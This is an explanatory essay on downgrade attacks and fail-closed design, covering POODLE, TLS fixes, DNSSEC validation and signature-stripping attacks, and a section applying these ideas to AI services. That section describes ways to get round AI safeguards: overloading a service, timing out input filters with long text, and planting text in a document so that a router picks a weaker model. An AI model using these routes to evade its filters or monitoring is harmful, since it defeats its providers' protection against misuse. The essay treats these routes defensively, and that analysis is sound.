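# Fail-closed design against forced fallback, from DNSSEC to AI systems

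## Downgrade attacks and the choice between failing open and failing closed

A downgrade attack makes a system use a weaker option it still supports when a stronger one is available. The attacker only has to make the stronger option fail or seem to fail, without breaking it. The system then automatically switches to something older or less protected, which its designers kept for emergencies or old equipment. This switch is a fallback, meaning a change to another model, mode or protocol version when the first choice fails, is overloaded or declines.

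Anyone who builds a security check into a system must also decide what happens when the check fails or cannot run. The system fails open if it continues without the check, and fails closed if it refuses service. An electric door lock that releases in a power cut fails open, which suits a fire exit but not a vault. DNSSEC, the security extension of the internet's naming system, fails closed when an answer that should carry a valid signature does not. In an AI service that runs several models and filters behind one interface, the same choice comes up at several points in every request, sometimes in parts that don't seem related to security.

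The terms are easiest to learn from POODLE, an attack on encrypted web connections that Google researchers published in October 2014. Engineers fixed the weakness long ago, and the drawbacks of each fix are on record.

### How POODLE worked

Browsers encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. TLS replaced an older protocol, SSL 3.0, in 1999. Fifteen years later, nearly all browsers still supported SSL 3.0, according to *This POODLE bites* (Möller, 2014), which announced the POODLE attack.

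Supporting old versions would have done little harm by itself, because TLS has a sound way of agreeing on a version. In the opening exchange, called the handshake, the browser sends the highest version it supports, and the server replies with the highest version they share. Both sides then verify that nobody altered the messages, so two modern parties should always end up on a modern version. But some servers had bugs that made them break off the connection when a browser offered a version they did not recognise. Browser makers worked around these bugs with what *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) calls the "downgrade dance". The browser offers its highest version first, and if the handshake fails, it reconnects and offers a lower one, if necessary all the way down to SSL 3.0.

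Each retry is a new connection, and the verification at the end covers only that connection's messages. If the browser offers nothing better than SSL 3.0, the connection uses SSL 3.0 and the verification passes. An attacker who can interfere with the network, for instance by running the wireless network in a café, can therefore block every attempt that offers TLS until the browser falls back to SSL 3.0. The browser is failing open, because it carries on without the proper negotiation when that negotiation fails.

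What the attacker gained came from a flaw in the way SSL 3.0 handles padding. The protocol can encrypt a message in blocks of, say, 16 bytes, each chained to the one before. To recover plaintext block P_i, the receiver decrypts ciphertext block C_i with the connection's key K and combines the result with the previous ciphertext block by the bitwise operation XOR (written ⊕):

P_i = D_K(C_i) ⊕ C_{i−1}

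Messages rarely fill their last block exactly, so the sender adds padding, and the last byte gives the number of padding bytes before it. When padding fills the whole last block, that byte is 15, and the receiver cannot check the other fifteen bytes because SSL 3.0 does not specify their values. The attack targets the login cookie, a short secret that the browser sends with its requests. Anyone who has the cookie can act as the user.

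1. A script on some page the victim has open makes the browser send requests to the target site. The attacker picks the length of the address and of the body so that padding fills the last block, C_n, and the first unknown byte of the cookie comes at the end of an earlier block, C_i.
2. On the network, the attacker overwrites C_n with a copy of C_i and passes the message on.
3. The server now decrypts the last block to D_K(C_i) ⊕ C_{n−1}. It accepts the message only if the final byte happens to be 15, which occurs about once in 256 tries. After a rejection, the attacker triggers another request.
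4. After an acceptance the cookie byte follows by arithmetic: P_i[15] = 15 ⊕ C_{n−1}[15] ⊕ C_{i−1}[15]. The attacker has seen everything on the right-hand side go by.
5. Making the address one byte shorter and the body one byte longer moves the next cookie byte into position.

At 256 requests per byte, an attacker needs about 5,000 requests to recover a twenty-character cookie. TLS does specify the padding, so the same attack on TLS would need all 16 bytes to be correct, which has a one in 2^128 chance of happening.

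Mozilla put SSL 3.0 at only about 0.3% of Firefox's encrypted connections, but almost all websites still allowed it. Keeping it available for those few connections exposed nearly all the rest. This is typical of downgrade attacks, where the risk depends on what a system will accept and very little on how often it uses the weaker option in normal operation.

### Three repairs

The browser makers had known that the retry was dangerous. In ImperialViolet's *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (2014), Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, called such behaviour "a landmine for the future" and wrote that the industry had adopted it long before and was stuck with it. Langley and Möller had already drafted a fix, which Chrome and Google's servers had used since February 2014.

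*TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) standardized a signal that lets servers detect an unnecessary fallback. A browser that retries a connection with a lower TLS version adds a marker to its list of supported ciphers. The marker is formatted like a cipher but doesn't name one, so old servers ignore it. An updated server compares the version offered with the highest version it supports. If its own is higher, the two sides could have used a better version and something has gone wrong between them, so the server fails closed by ending the connection with an error.

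A network glitch can also cause a needless retry, so the error does not prove an attack. A browser that receives the error can try again with its highest version, and if a glitch was the cause, the user experiences only a short delay. An attacker who keeps cutting the connection can still keep the user off the site but can no longer read the cookie, which is the usual tradeoff in failing closed.

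The signal works only if both browser and server have the update, and clients are advised but not required to send it. Moeller and Langley allow a client to omit it when a smooth fallback matters more than the added security of the newest version, for instance in the first months after that version's release, when some connections would otherwise fail altogether. They strongly recommend sending it on any fallback to SSL 3.0. A designer can therefore fail open on one step and closed on another, depending on how bad the lower option is.

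TLS 1.3 (2018) moved the protection into the server's reply. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* defines the goal as having both sides settle on the same parameters they would have chosen with no attacker present. Every server sends 32 random bytes during the handshake. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 negotiates an older version, it must replace the last eight bytes with a fixed pattern, the text DOWNGRD followed by a number. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 must end the connection if it receives this pattern. An attacker cannot remove the pattern undetected in the usual modes of the older versions, because the server signs a message that includes those bytes. Static RSA, an older way of exchanging keys, has no such signature, so the pattern gives no protection there. The check also catches the downgrade dance, because a server that supports TLS 1.3 includes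 the pattern when it answers a retry at an older version. Rescorla advises against such retries in any case.

The most direct fix was to remove the old versions. Langley argued for this within hours of the announcement. He expected that many servers would never install the signal, and he accepted that removal would break some sites. Chrome 39 stopped falling back to SSL 3.0 on November 18, 2014, and Firefox 34 dropped the protocol on December 1. The PKI Consortium (2014) reported that support for SSL 3.0 among 200,000 leading sites fell from 98% to 61% in a month. The following June, *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015) banned the protocol, partly because it could not be repaired. The fixes for its flaws depend on extensions, which arrived only with TLS 1.0.

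TLS 1.0 and 1.1 were also deprecated in 2021. Moriarty and Farrell (2021), in *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, give a reason relevant to any design with a fallback. These versions protect the record of the negotiation with SHA-1, an ageing hash function, and an attacker able to carry out 2^77 operations could forge that record and force a downgrade. The protection against downgrades was therefore only as strong as the old version's cryptography. Moriarty and Farrell also note that systems that cannot use TLS 1.2 or later lose their connection to everyone who follows the rule. Few such systems remain on the public web. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, found TLS 1.3 on 576,464 sites, TLS 1.2 on 70,395 and TLS 1.0 on 106. These figures appear to count the version each site used with the scanner. If so, the 106 excludes sites that used a newer version but would still accept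 TLS 1.0 on request.

Removing SSL 3.0 did not stop every POODLE attack. In December 2014 ImperialViolet's *The POODLE bites again* (2014) reported that several major sites were vulnerable over TLS, without any downgrade. Network equipment from at least two manufacturers, F5 and A10, decrypted TLS messages using the lax padding rules of SSL 3.0, so connections with the right version number lacked the protection that version was supposed to provide. A downgrade defense that checks a label, such as a protocol version or the name of an AI model, depends on the label matching what actually runs.

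### Where an AI service can fall back

A request to an AI service passes through several components before the user sees a reply. The order and details vary, but a common arrangement has a router that chooses which of several models answers, a filter on the request, the model itself, a filter on the reply, and a log that the provider's staff or software can examine later. The filters are often classifiers, which are models that label a text as dangerous or harmless and can trigger a block. Safeguards are anything that limits harmful use or behaviour of an AI system, including the filters, the monitoring, and the model's own training to refuse some requests. A fallback can occur at each stage of handling a request.

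| Stage | What can go wrong | Fallback | Protection at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | The first-choice model is overloaded or offline | Another model answers | Safeguards that exist only around the first model |
| Input filter | The classifier times out or crashes | The request goes through without a label | The block on dangerous requests |
| Model | The model returns an error or declines | The software retries with another model or a simpler mode | The first model's refusal training |
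| Output filter | The filter cannot keep up with the reply | The user receives unchecked text | The block on dangerous replies |
| Log | Storage fails or fills up | The service answers and keeps no record | Later detection of misuse |

Most of these fallbacks exist for the same reason as the browsers' retry: people want an answer and dislike errors. Refusing can also do more harm here than it did in TLS. A browser that received the fallback error could usually reconnect at once with a higher protocol version. When a provider's main model is down, the provider may have nothing better than the fallback to offer, so failing closed means no service until the main model returns.

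AI systems also differ from TLS in that "less capable" and "less protected" are separate properties, so a "weaker" system could be either. Barnes and colleagues wrote that any version of TLS is more secure than SSL 3.0, and the newer versions also had more features, so a downgrade was worse in both respects. A small old AI model is less capable, but the newest model with its output filter switched off is exactly as capable as before and less protected.

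A less capable model can therefore be the safer choice. If someone asks for help with a task that only a very strong model could manage, such as designing a novel pathogen, a model that cannot do it poses little danger even if it does not refuse. A provider might send suspicious requests to such a model on purpose. This does not help when the harm takes little skill. Almost any model can write a threatening letter, so preventing that harm depends on whether the model refuses or a filter catches the text. A weak model can also harm honest users, for example by giving someone the wrong dose of a medicine when a stronger model would have given the right one.

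A provider therefore needs to specify the required protection, meaning the safeguards a request must receive whichever model or mode answers it, rather than rank the models from best to worst and forbid a step down. A fallback may annoy the user, but it is a security failure only if it removes the required protection. In that case, it is a failure even if the replacement model is newer and more capable.

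### Who the attacker is

In POODLE, both the victim and the website would have preferred a modern connection, and the attacker was a third party who wanted to weaken their session. The repairs could therefore rely heavily on the browser, whose owner benefits when it sends the fallback signal and looks for the pattern in the server's random bytes.

AI services have third-party attackers as well. They might flood a service with traffic so that other customers' requests spill over to a backup model. The wording of a request can also affect which model a router picks, so an attacker might plant text in a document that another person's AI agent will read, worded to make the router pick a weaker model. The customer's own software can guard against such attackers by rejecting replies from any model other than the one it requested, provided that the attacker cannot forge the evidence of which model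 replied.

The attacker can also be the user. Someone whom the main model has refused to help with a crime gains from reaching a model or mode with fewer safeguards, and this person controls the client. Two of the TLS repairs therefore fail. If the client is supposed to mark its retries, the user can leave out the mark, an omission that Moeller and Langley warn enables downgrade attacks even between honest parties. If the client is supposed to disconnect when the reply shows signs of a downgrade, the user can ignore the signs and keep the reply. Only removing the weaker option still works, because the server then refuses it to everyone. Client-side checks protect against third parties but not against the user, so the provider has to enforce protection against misuse.

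Even if the provider runs checks, the client still needs its own. A provider can enforce all its filters without the hospital knowing that a smaller model has been answering its questions since the morning.

### Four questions for any fallback

Systems as different as a browser and an AI agent can be compared by asking the same things about each fallback.

1. **What triggers the fallback?** For POODLE it was any failed handshake, whatever the cause. The browser could not distinguish an old server from a cut cable or an attack, and treated them all as an old server. In an AI service the trigger may be a timeout, an error code, a spending limit or a refusal by the first model.
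2. **Who can cause the trigger?** Breaking a handshake took only a place on the network between browser and site. With AI the answer varies a great deal. Few outsiders can take down a data centre, but if a filter times out on very long inputs, anyone who can paste a long text can switch it off.
3. **What protection does the request lose?** Under SSL 3.0 it was the secrecy of the cookie, and with it the user's account. This has to be asked separately from what the request loses in quality, and the answer may be "nothing".
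4. **Who learns of the fallback?** Before the repairs, the server saw only what looked like an old browser, and the browser saw what looked like an old server. The fallback signal gave the server the missing fact, and the pattern in TLS 1.3 gave it to the browser. An AI provider has more parties to think about: the user, the business whose product contains the model, and its own staff. It may have reason to inform some and not others, since an error message that reports a failed filter is useful to an honest customer and just as useful to someone who has been trying to make the filter fail.

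## How a DNSSEC resolver refuses answers it cannot verify

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory. It maps names such as www.example.com to the numerical addresses of servers, and it holds other facts about a name, such as which machine accepts its mail. A phone or laptop sends its query to a resolver, a server that looks up names for users and usually belongs to their internet provider. The resolver starts at the root of the system, whose servers refer it to the servers for .com. Those refer it to the servers for example.com, which return the answer. The resolver keeps the answer for a while and reuses it for other users who look up the same name. Each separately managed part of the directory is called a zone, and the zone above it is its parent.

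The original DNS design gives a resolver no way to tell a real answer from a forged one. Anyone who gets a convincing reply to the resolver before the real one arrives can send its users to a server they choose, and because the resolver reuses answers, one forgery can affect many people. Interference with DNS is common. *How we measure* (2023), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, mentions national censorship, court orders, malware and attacks that redirect people's software.

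DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the directory. A zone's owner signs its records with a private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. According to ISC, which maintains the name server software BIND, DNSSEC does not encrypt or hide anything, and its designers made sure old, unsigned domains would keep working. A resolver must therefore still accept unsigned answers from domains that have not adopted DNSSEC. A downgrade attack tries to exploit this weaker option by making a signed domain look unsigned.

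### The records that DNSSEC adds

The rules for signing and checking are in Arends, Austein and colleagues (2005), in *Protocol Modifications for the DNS Security Extensions*, known as RFC 4035. A signature covers a set of records with the same name and type, such as all the mail servers for one name. DNSSEC uses four main kinds of record:

- DNSKEY holds one of the zone's public keys.
- RRSIG holds the signature on one set of records, with a start date, an expiry date and a number that identifies the key.
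- DS (Delegation Signer) holds a hash, or short fingerprint, of a key in the child zone. It is in the parent zone, and the parent signs it.
- NSEC proves that something does not exist. It lists the types of record at one name and gives the next name in the zone's sorted order.

A signed NSEC record shows that a zone has no names between two given names. RFC 4035 includes a sample zone called "example", in which the name after b.example is ns1.example. If someone asks for ml.example, the server returns the NSEC record that runs from b.example to ns1.example. Since ml.example would have to come between them, it does not exist. A second NSEC record shows that the zone has no wildcard, a catch-all entry that could have answered instead. Because a zone has a limited number of gaps between names, its owner can sign a record for each gap in advance, and the server can use these records to deny any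 name that does not exist.

A newer record, NSEC3, serves the same purpose but uses hashes of the names. With plain NSEC, anyone can list the whole zone by following each record to the next name.

### One lookup from the root down

Suppose a mail program looks up which server accepts mail for x.w.example, a name in the sample zone. A validating resolver, which checks DNSSEC signatures, follows these steps.

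1. The resolver already has the root zone's public key, which came with its software or configuration. This is its trust anchor. It fetches the root's DNSKEY records and checks that the trust anchor is among them and has signed the set. It can now rely on every key in the set.
2. The root's servers refer the resolver to the servers for "example". The referral includes a DS record for "example" and the root's signature on it, which the resolver verifies with a root key.
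3. The resolver asks the servers for "example" for that zone's keys and receives two. The hash of one of them matches the DS record, and this key has signed the set containing both, so the resolver can rely on the second key as well.
4. The servers for "example" reply that xx.example accepts mail for x.w.example. The RRSIG record with the reply identifies the second key and is valid from April 9 to May 9, 2004. The resolver checks the dates, verifies the signature and passes the answer on.

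Arends and colleagues list the steps in this order for clarity, but allow software to perform them in any order. A busy resolver usually has the results of the first three steps in memory.

### Four verdicts

A resolver must be able to work out whether an answer should have a signature at all. RFC 4035 distinguishes four cases.

| Verdict | What the resolver has found | What the client receives |
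|---|---|---|
| Secure | A chain of signed keys and DS records leads from the trust anchor to the answer, and the signature verifies | The answer, which the resolver can mark as authentic |
| Insecure | The resolver has established that no such chain leads to this zone | The answer, without the mark |
| Bogus | The chain should exist, but a signature fails or a required record is missing | SERVFAIL, a general error code, and no answer |
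| Indeterminate | The resolver cannot get the records that would show whether to expect a signature | Usually SERVFAIL |

"Insecure" means that the domain has the same protection it had before DNSSEC existed, and does not indicate a problem. A bogus answer can result from an attack, a configuration mistake or corrupted data. The resolver cannot distinguish these causes and refuses the answer in every case, unlike the browsers in the POODLE attack, which fell back.

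The status "indeterminate" typically arises when a resolver cannot reach any server that supports DNSSEC for the relevant zones. The resolver then has no proof that the zone is unsigned, so it cannot justify the status "insecure". RFC 4035 does not specify a separate response for "indeterminate".

The standard also limits how long a refusal lasts. Many failures persist, for instance when an owner forgets to renew a signature, so a resolver may cache the failure and stop repeating the query. But an attacker who corrupted a single reply could then keep a domain unavailable long after the attack ended. Arends and colleagues therefore recommend that resolvers cache failures only briefly, and only after the same query has failed several times.

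If a client sets the Checking Disabled flag in its query, the resolver returns the data even when its own check fails. The flag is for clients that verify signatures themselves and may have better information than the resolver, whose check could fail because of something as simple as a wrong clock.

### What happens when an attacker strips the signatures

An attacker who controls network equipment between the resolver and the servers for "example" might want to receive the mail for x.w.example. If the attacker changes the mail server's name in the reply, the signature no longer matches and the answer is bogus. So the attacker also deletes the RRSIG record, which makes the reply look exactly like one from a domain that has never used DNSSEC.

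This fails because the resolver determines whether the domain is signed from a DS record for "example", signed by the root, rather than from the reply. That record means every answer from this zone should come with a signature. Arends and colleagues state that a resolver must not take missing DNSSEC data in a response, by itself, as a sign that none exists. The resolver therefore treats the stripped reply as bogus and returns SERVFAIL to the mail program.

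The attacker can try one level higher and delete the DS record from the root's referral. But a referral from a signed zone must contain either a DS record or a signed NSEC record proving that there is none. If both are missing, the resolver must ask the parent's servers for the DS record directly. If the attacker blocks or strips that reply too, the resolver still has no proof that "example" is unsigned.

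An attacker could get the resolver to accept unsigned answers only with a signed proof that the domain has no DS record. The sample zone contains a real proof of this kind for b.example, which has no DNSSEC. The domain's NSEC record in the parent zone lists the record types NS, RRSIG and NSEC but not DS, so the resolver can accept unsigned answers from b.example. To do the same for "example", the attacker would need such a record from the root zone, and cannot produce one without the root's private key.

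An attacker can't reuse a genuine record either. The proof for b.example applies only to that name. The NSEC record at the top of the "example" zone also lists no DS, but DS records are always in the parent zone, so their absence from the child's record doesn't show that the parent has none. The resolver must use the parent's NSEC record, which it can tell from the child's because only the child's lists SOA, a type found at the top of every zone.

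An old proof is more useful to the attacker. If "example" adopted DNSSEC last week, the root's earlier proof that "example" had no DS record still verifies until its signature expires. The signatures in the sample zone last 30 days. Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can replay an outdated record, but only if the resolver's clock is roughly right.

In the other cases the attacker gets no mail. The user gets no answer either, but someone who can alter replies on the network could have blocked those replies anyway.

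### Several signing algorithms

A resolver also treats a domain as insecure, the same as if it were unsigned, when the resolver supports none of the algorithms listed in the domain's DS records, even if those records are correct. Without this exception, a domain that adopted a new algorithm would become unreachable for everyone whose resolver was out of date.

The exception creates a risk for domains that use two algorithms. If a resolver supports only one of them, an attacker could delete the signature it can check and leave the other, hoping that the resolver will treat the zone as one it has no means of verifying. To prevent this, *Multiple Algorithm Rules in DNSSEC* (Huque, Thomassen and colleagues, 2026) sets the rule that interference may turn a "secure" result into "bogus" but never into "insecure". The document is a July Internet-Draft, a working paper for a possible internet standard.

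Under the current rules, a zone must have signatures in every algorithm that its DS records list, though a resolver should accept any single valid signature. A resolver that supports at least one listed algorithm can therefore expect a signature it can check, and treat a missing one as a failure.

This causes problems for domains that use two DNS companies, either permanently in case one has an outage or temporarily while moving between them. For example, one company might sign with the old algorithm 7 and the other with the newer algorithm 13. A resolver that no longer supports algorithm 7 may get a reply from the first company. It cannot distinguish this reply from one whose algorithm 13 signature an attacker has removed, so it returns SERVFAIL even though nobody has interfered.

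Huque and colleagues propose relaxing the signing rule for "universal" algorithms, which practically every resolver supports, starting with numbers 8 and 13. A signature in one universal algorithm would then be enough. If a resolver's operator has switched off an algorithm that is or once was universal, the resolver would have to treat every zone that lists that algorithm as unsigned, even if the resolver supports another algorithm on the list.

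That gives up some protection on a few resolvers. But the choice between "insecure" and a full check would depend only on the DS records and the resolver's own settings, regardless of which signatures arrive with a reply. An attacker on the network can change the reply but not the signed DS records. Under either version of the rules, an attacker might still be able to forge a signature using the weakest listed algorithm.

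### The recipient of the error must refuse too

A resolver's refusal does not protect a client that then gets the answer elsewhere. Most devices have a list of several resolvers, and according to APNIC, a client that receives SERVFAIL will usually send the same query to the next one. If any resolver on the list does not check signatures, the client can still get the answer that the first one withheld. The browsers' downgrade dance worked the same way, except that the browser fell back to an older protocol version instead of another resolver.

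APNIC measures how often this happens by placing between 15 and 20 million online advertisements a day. A script in each advertisement tries to load two web addresses, one with a valid DNSSEC signature and one with an invalid one. Some clients load both, even though APNIC's servers have seen a resolver request the keys needed for validation. APNIC counts these clients as partly validating, but they can still end up with a forged answer.

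The connection between client and resolver also needs protection. An attacker there could mark a forged answer as authentic or set the Checking Disabled flag in a query. Arends and colleagues therefore say that clients that don't check answers themselves should rely on the resolver's validation only if they trust the resolver and reach it over a secure channel.

Certificate authorities, which issue the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website, have a stricter rule. An attacker who deceives one of them can impersonate the site to anyone. Before issuing a certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, often through DNS. It also looks for a CAA record, in which the domain's owner can list the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it.

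If a domain has no CAA record, any certificate authority may issue a certificate for it. *SERVFAIL and the DNSSEC requirements* (Katerbarg, 2026) started a discussion in which Jacob Hoffman-Andrews explained the consequence. The other DNS checks require the authority to find a particular record, so a failed lookup automatically stops issuance. With CAA, an authority that mistakes an error for a missing record will go ahead, so an attacker only has to make the lookup fail to bypass the check.

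CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025) closed this gap for signed domains. Twenty-five certificate authorities in the forum, which also includes browser makers, voted for the change, and none voted against it. Since March 15, 2026, certificate authorities have had to validate DNSSEC where a domain uses it, and they must not treat a validation error as permission to issue a certificate. The forum's *Ballot SC100* (2026) later gathered the DNSSEC rules in one place without changing what they require.

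The current text, CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly‐Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), also forbids certificate authorities from disabling DNSSEC validation for CAA lookups and most checks of domain control. Some e-mail checks are partly exempt. Authorities repeat many of their checks from several places on the network, but validation is required only at the main one.

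A certificate authority may still treat a failed CAA lookup as permission to issue a certificate, but only if the fault lies outside its own systems, it has retried the lookup at least once, and it has confirmed that the domain is "insecure" as RFC 4035 defines the term. Geoff Keating proposed the last condition in 2017 to replace a looser phrase about a chain to the root. Markham (2017), in *DNSSEC validation for CAA record lookup failure*, agreed that RFC 4035's test was exactly the one authorities needed to apply.

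The error code alone does not show whether DNSSEC validation failed, because SERVFAIL is older than DNSSEC and also covers ordinary breakdowns. Katerbarg gave two test domains that both return SERVFAIL, one because its signatures fail to verify and the other because its servers are unreachable. A certificate authority must not issue a certificate for the first, but it may treat the second failure as permission because that domain is unsigned. Henry Birge-Lee, who believed he had written the line in question, confirmed that he meant it to cover only errors from DNSSEC validation.

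A certificate authority therefore has to check the parent zone to find out whether the domain is signed. Sectigo, one such authority, tells its customers that if the parent has a DS record for the domain, any DNS or DNSSEC error blocks the certificate.

Honest domain owners can be blocked in the same way. In *No CAA + DNSSEC*, a thread on the Let's Encrypt forum, a signed domain had no CAA record and so placed no limit on which certificate authorities could issue certificates for it. Let's Encrypt, itself a certificate authority, still refused to issue one because the signed proof that the record did not exist was missing.

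### The conditions behind a safe refusal

In the POODLE attack, the browser could find out what a server supported only through the connection that the attacker was disrupting. A validating resolver determines what to expect from a zone by checking a record in the parent zone that the attacker cannot forge. The parent's key depends on the zone above it, and so on up to the root. The root has no parent, so the resolver must get the root key some other way.

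IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes how resolvers get and update the root key. IANA manages the root zone's data and publishes the key, which software vendors often include in their regular updates. Many resolvers can also replace the key automatically, accepting a new one after it has been in the root zone, signed by the current key, for a set period.

DNSSEC's root key changed for the second time in October 2026. The new key began signing on October 11, and the old one is due to be revoked on January 11, 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) from JPRS, which runs Japan's .jp domain. The change went largely smoothly, but Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* mentions an administrator whose older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed domains, which left e-mail undelivered. A resolver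 with an outdated trust anchor rejects correct answers as well as forged ones, so the anchor needs to be kept up to date as well as protected.

It also matters that a signature either verifies or doesn't, with no threshold to choose. Two correctly working resolvers with the same keys, data and time should agree. When a legitimate domain fails the check, the cause is a fault that someone can find and repair, such as an expired signature. A classifier, by contrast, will sometimes be wrong even when it works as designed, so a rule that refuses every doubtful case would permanently turn away some harmless requests.

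DNSSEC applies its strict rule only to domains whose owners have opted in by having a DS record placed in the parent zone. In *DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC)*, Hoffman calls DNSSEC the best current practice for authenticating DNS data, but its use remains optional. The CA/Browser Forum expected its rule to leave most lookups unaffected because few of the domains in certificates used DNSSEC. This made the rule easier to adopt, but domains that don't use DNSSEC still lack its protection against forged answers.

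## Attacks that weakened DNSSEC validation, and the limits of the design

Under RFC 4035, a resolver must return an error when an attacker has stripped or altered the signatures on a reply from a signed domain. In 2021 several large public resolvers, including Google's and Cloudflare's, accepted the attacker's data instead. Heftrig, Shulman and Waidner demonstrated this in *Downgrading DNSSEC* (2023) by planting fake records for signed domains in the resolvers' caches. They found that 35% of the resolvers serving web users were vulnerable in 2021. The share fell to 5.03% in 2022, after they reported the problem to the operators.

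The attack exploited the exception that lets a resolver treat a domain as unsigned if the resolver supports none of the algorithms in the domain's DS records. That decision should depend only on the signed DS records, but the vulnerable resolvers also relied on the algorithm number in the reply, which an attacker can change.

The researchers studied another downgrade, in which the resolver still checks a signature but relies on the weakest algorithm that the domain uses. Correct software resists the attack that switches validation off, but it is vulnerable to this downgrade because, under the rules, it should accept any valid signature.

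### Switching validation off

*Poster: The Unintended Consequences of Algorithm Agility in DNSSEC* (Heftrig, Shulman and Waidner, 2022) describes an attacker who controls the network between the resolver and the domain's servers.

1. The attacker gets someone to look up a name in the victim's domain, for instance by placing an image from that domain in an online advertisement.
2. The resolver passes the query to the domain's servers, which return the correct record and its signature.
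3. On the way back, the attacker puts a false record into the reply and changes the algorithm number in the RRSIG record to one that the resolver does not support.
4. The false record does not match the signature, so a check would fail. The vulnerable resolver sees an unfamiliar algorithm, skips the check and stores the false record for everyone who asks next.

An answer that should have been classed as "bogus" is now classed as "insecure". The only sign the client could notice is the missing authenticated data (AD) flag, which most answers lack anyway because few domains use DNSSEC.

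The researchers put a proxy in front of the name server for their own domains that altered its replies, so no real domain lost its protection. They queried open resolvers, which answer anyone, and reached the resolvers of ordinary web users through an advertising network. A script in each advertisement loaded images from a series of test domains, and the server's logs showed which clients had accepted an altered answer. Cloudflare, Google Public DNS, OpenDNS and AdGuard failed the test, as did 13.37% of the open resolvers.

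The poster reports that 44.79% of the 2,476 validating resolvers used by web users were vulnerable, or about 1,109, while the later paper reports 35%. A resolver counted as vulnerable if it failed with at least one combination of algorithms in the DS records, and some combinations were rare. The poster lists 978 resolvers that failed with domains using algorithms 15 and 16 together. Few resolvers supported 16 at the time, and only about 5% of the signed domains in the researchers' list used 15. An attacker could therefore not have forged answers for every signed domain at nearly half of the resolvers, although one vulnerable combination anywhere in the chain above a target was enough to forge answers for it.

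The vulnerable resolvers also depended heavily on two companies. In the advertising study, 921 vulnerable resolvers used Google's service and 276 used Cloudflare's, with some overlap. This probably explains the steep fall to 5.03%, since a repair at Google would have protected hundreds of other resolvers whose owners did nothing. It also means the poster's count predates Google's repair, so the gap between 45% and 35% more likely reflects a different sample or counting method than progress over time.

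The poster also describes a longer-lasting attack. After disabling the check on one reply, the attacker plants their own key in the cache and can later sign false records that the resolver accepts as valid. In *BlackHat Presentation on DNSSEC Downgrade attack*, a thread on a DNS operators' mailing list, Thomassen (2022) doubted that anyone had carried this out. The resolver would have to trust a key because of a DS record it had never verified, and then mark answers as authentic on that basis. Thomassen, who had worked on the project before falling out with the other researchers, wrote that its measurement software could not test this at the time. There is much stronger evidence that an attacker can plant single unverified records.

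An attacker does not always need to be on the network path. *Poster: Off-Path DNSSEC Downgrade Attacks* describes an attack that uses IP fragmentation. When a reply is too large for some link on its route, the network splits it into fragments, and the resolver reassembles them. The attacker sends a forged fragment, which the resolver joins to a genuine one, overwriting the algorithm number. In tests against a resolver they had set up, the researchers found that about 7,700 domains were vulnerable.

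### Falling to the weakest algorithm

Suppose a domain signs its records with both an old algorithm and a new one, and a resolver supports both. If an attacker has learned to forge signatures in the old algorithm, the new one gives no protection. The attacker deletes the new signature, changes the record and forges a matching signature in the old algorithm. The resolver finds one valid signature and marks the answer as authentic.

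The same applies to DS records, where a parent zone can list fingerprints of a key under two hash functions. An attacker who could construct a different key with the same fingerprint under the weaker function could take over the domain. Thomassen pointed out that these attacks need a "very broken" algorithm, whereas rewriting an algorithm number takes no cryptographic skill.

Resolvers accept a single valid signature because the standard changed in 2013. According to APNIC's *Edge cases in DNSSEC validation with multiple algorithms* (2025), a reply previously counted as bogus if the signature in any algorithm failed, even an algorithm the resolver did not recognize. A domain that added a new algorithm could therefore become unreachable through older resolvers. The strict rule would also cause failures during routine key changes, when a domain's servers briefly publish different keys.

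SIDN Labs, the research team of the Dutch .nl registry, tested this in practice and published the results in the same article. It sent 64 queries from about 10,000 measurement devices around the world and received answers from 11,224 distinct resolvers. The test domains used algorithms 8 and 13, which every validating resolver must support, and Falcon-512, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Falcon has no official number in DNSSEC, so the team gave it the unassigned number 251.

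Nearly all resolvers correctly ignored the algorithm number they did not recognize. But many seemed to check signatures in ascending order of algorithm number and stop at the first valid one. Since new algorithms receive higher numbers, a resolver often never checks the newer signature, even if it supports the algorithm. A domain that adds a quantum-resistant signature beside an old one therefore gains almost nothing, whether or not anyone attacks it. A few resolvers also stopped after the first invalid signature, so they returned an error when the signature in algorithm 8 was invalid and the one in 13 was valid, but accepted the reverse. The team suspects this is a side effect of defenses against KeyTrap, an attack that overloads a resolver by making it check too many signatures.

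*DNSSEC Strict Mode* (Schwartz, 2021) proposed a fix within the protocol more than a year before the dispute over the downgrade attacks. A domain's owner would set a flag on one of its keys, and a resolver that supported that key's algorithm would reject any record without a valid signature made with that algorithm. The domain would then be as strong as its strongest flagged algorithm. Schwartz argued that this would let owners add an algorithm before everyone trusted it, such as one country's preferred standard or a new quantum-resistant algorithm that might turn out to be weak.

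The flag would have required resolvers to check more signatures and made replies larger. If an owner added a weak algorithm and relied on the flag, the domain would become less safe for everyone whose resolver did not support the flag. The proposal expired in August 2021 without adoption. Unbound, a widely used resolver program, has an optional setting that requires a signature in every listed algorithm, but Schwartz noted that most resolvers follow the more lenient standard.

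TLS 1.3 can guard against a weaker choice because the browser and server negotiate during a live connection, so each can compare the result with what the other supports. In DNSSEC, the domain's owner often signs the records long before anyone asks for them, and the resolver never tells the owner which algorithms it supports or prefers. The resolver therefore has no agreed choice to compare with the signature it receives.

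### Bugs or algorithm agility

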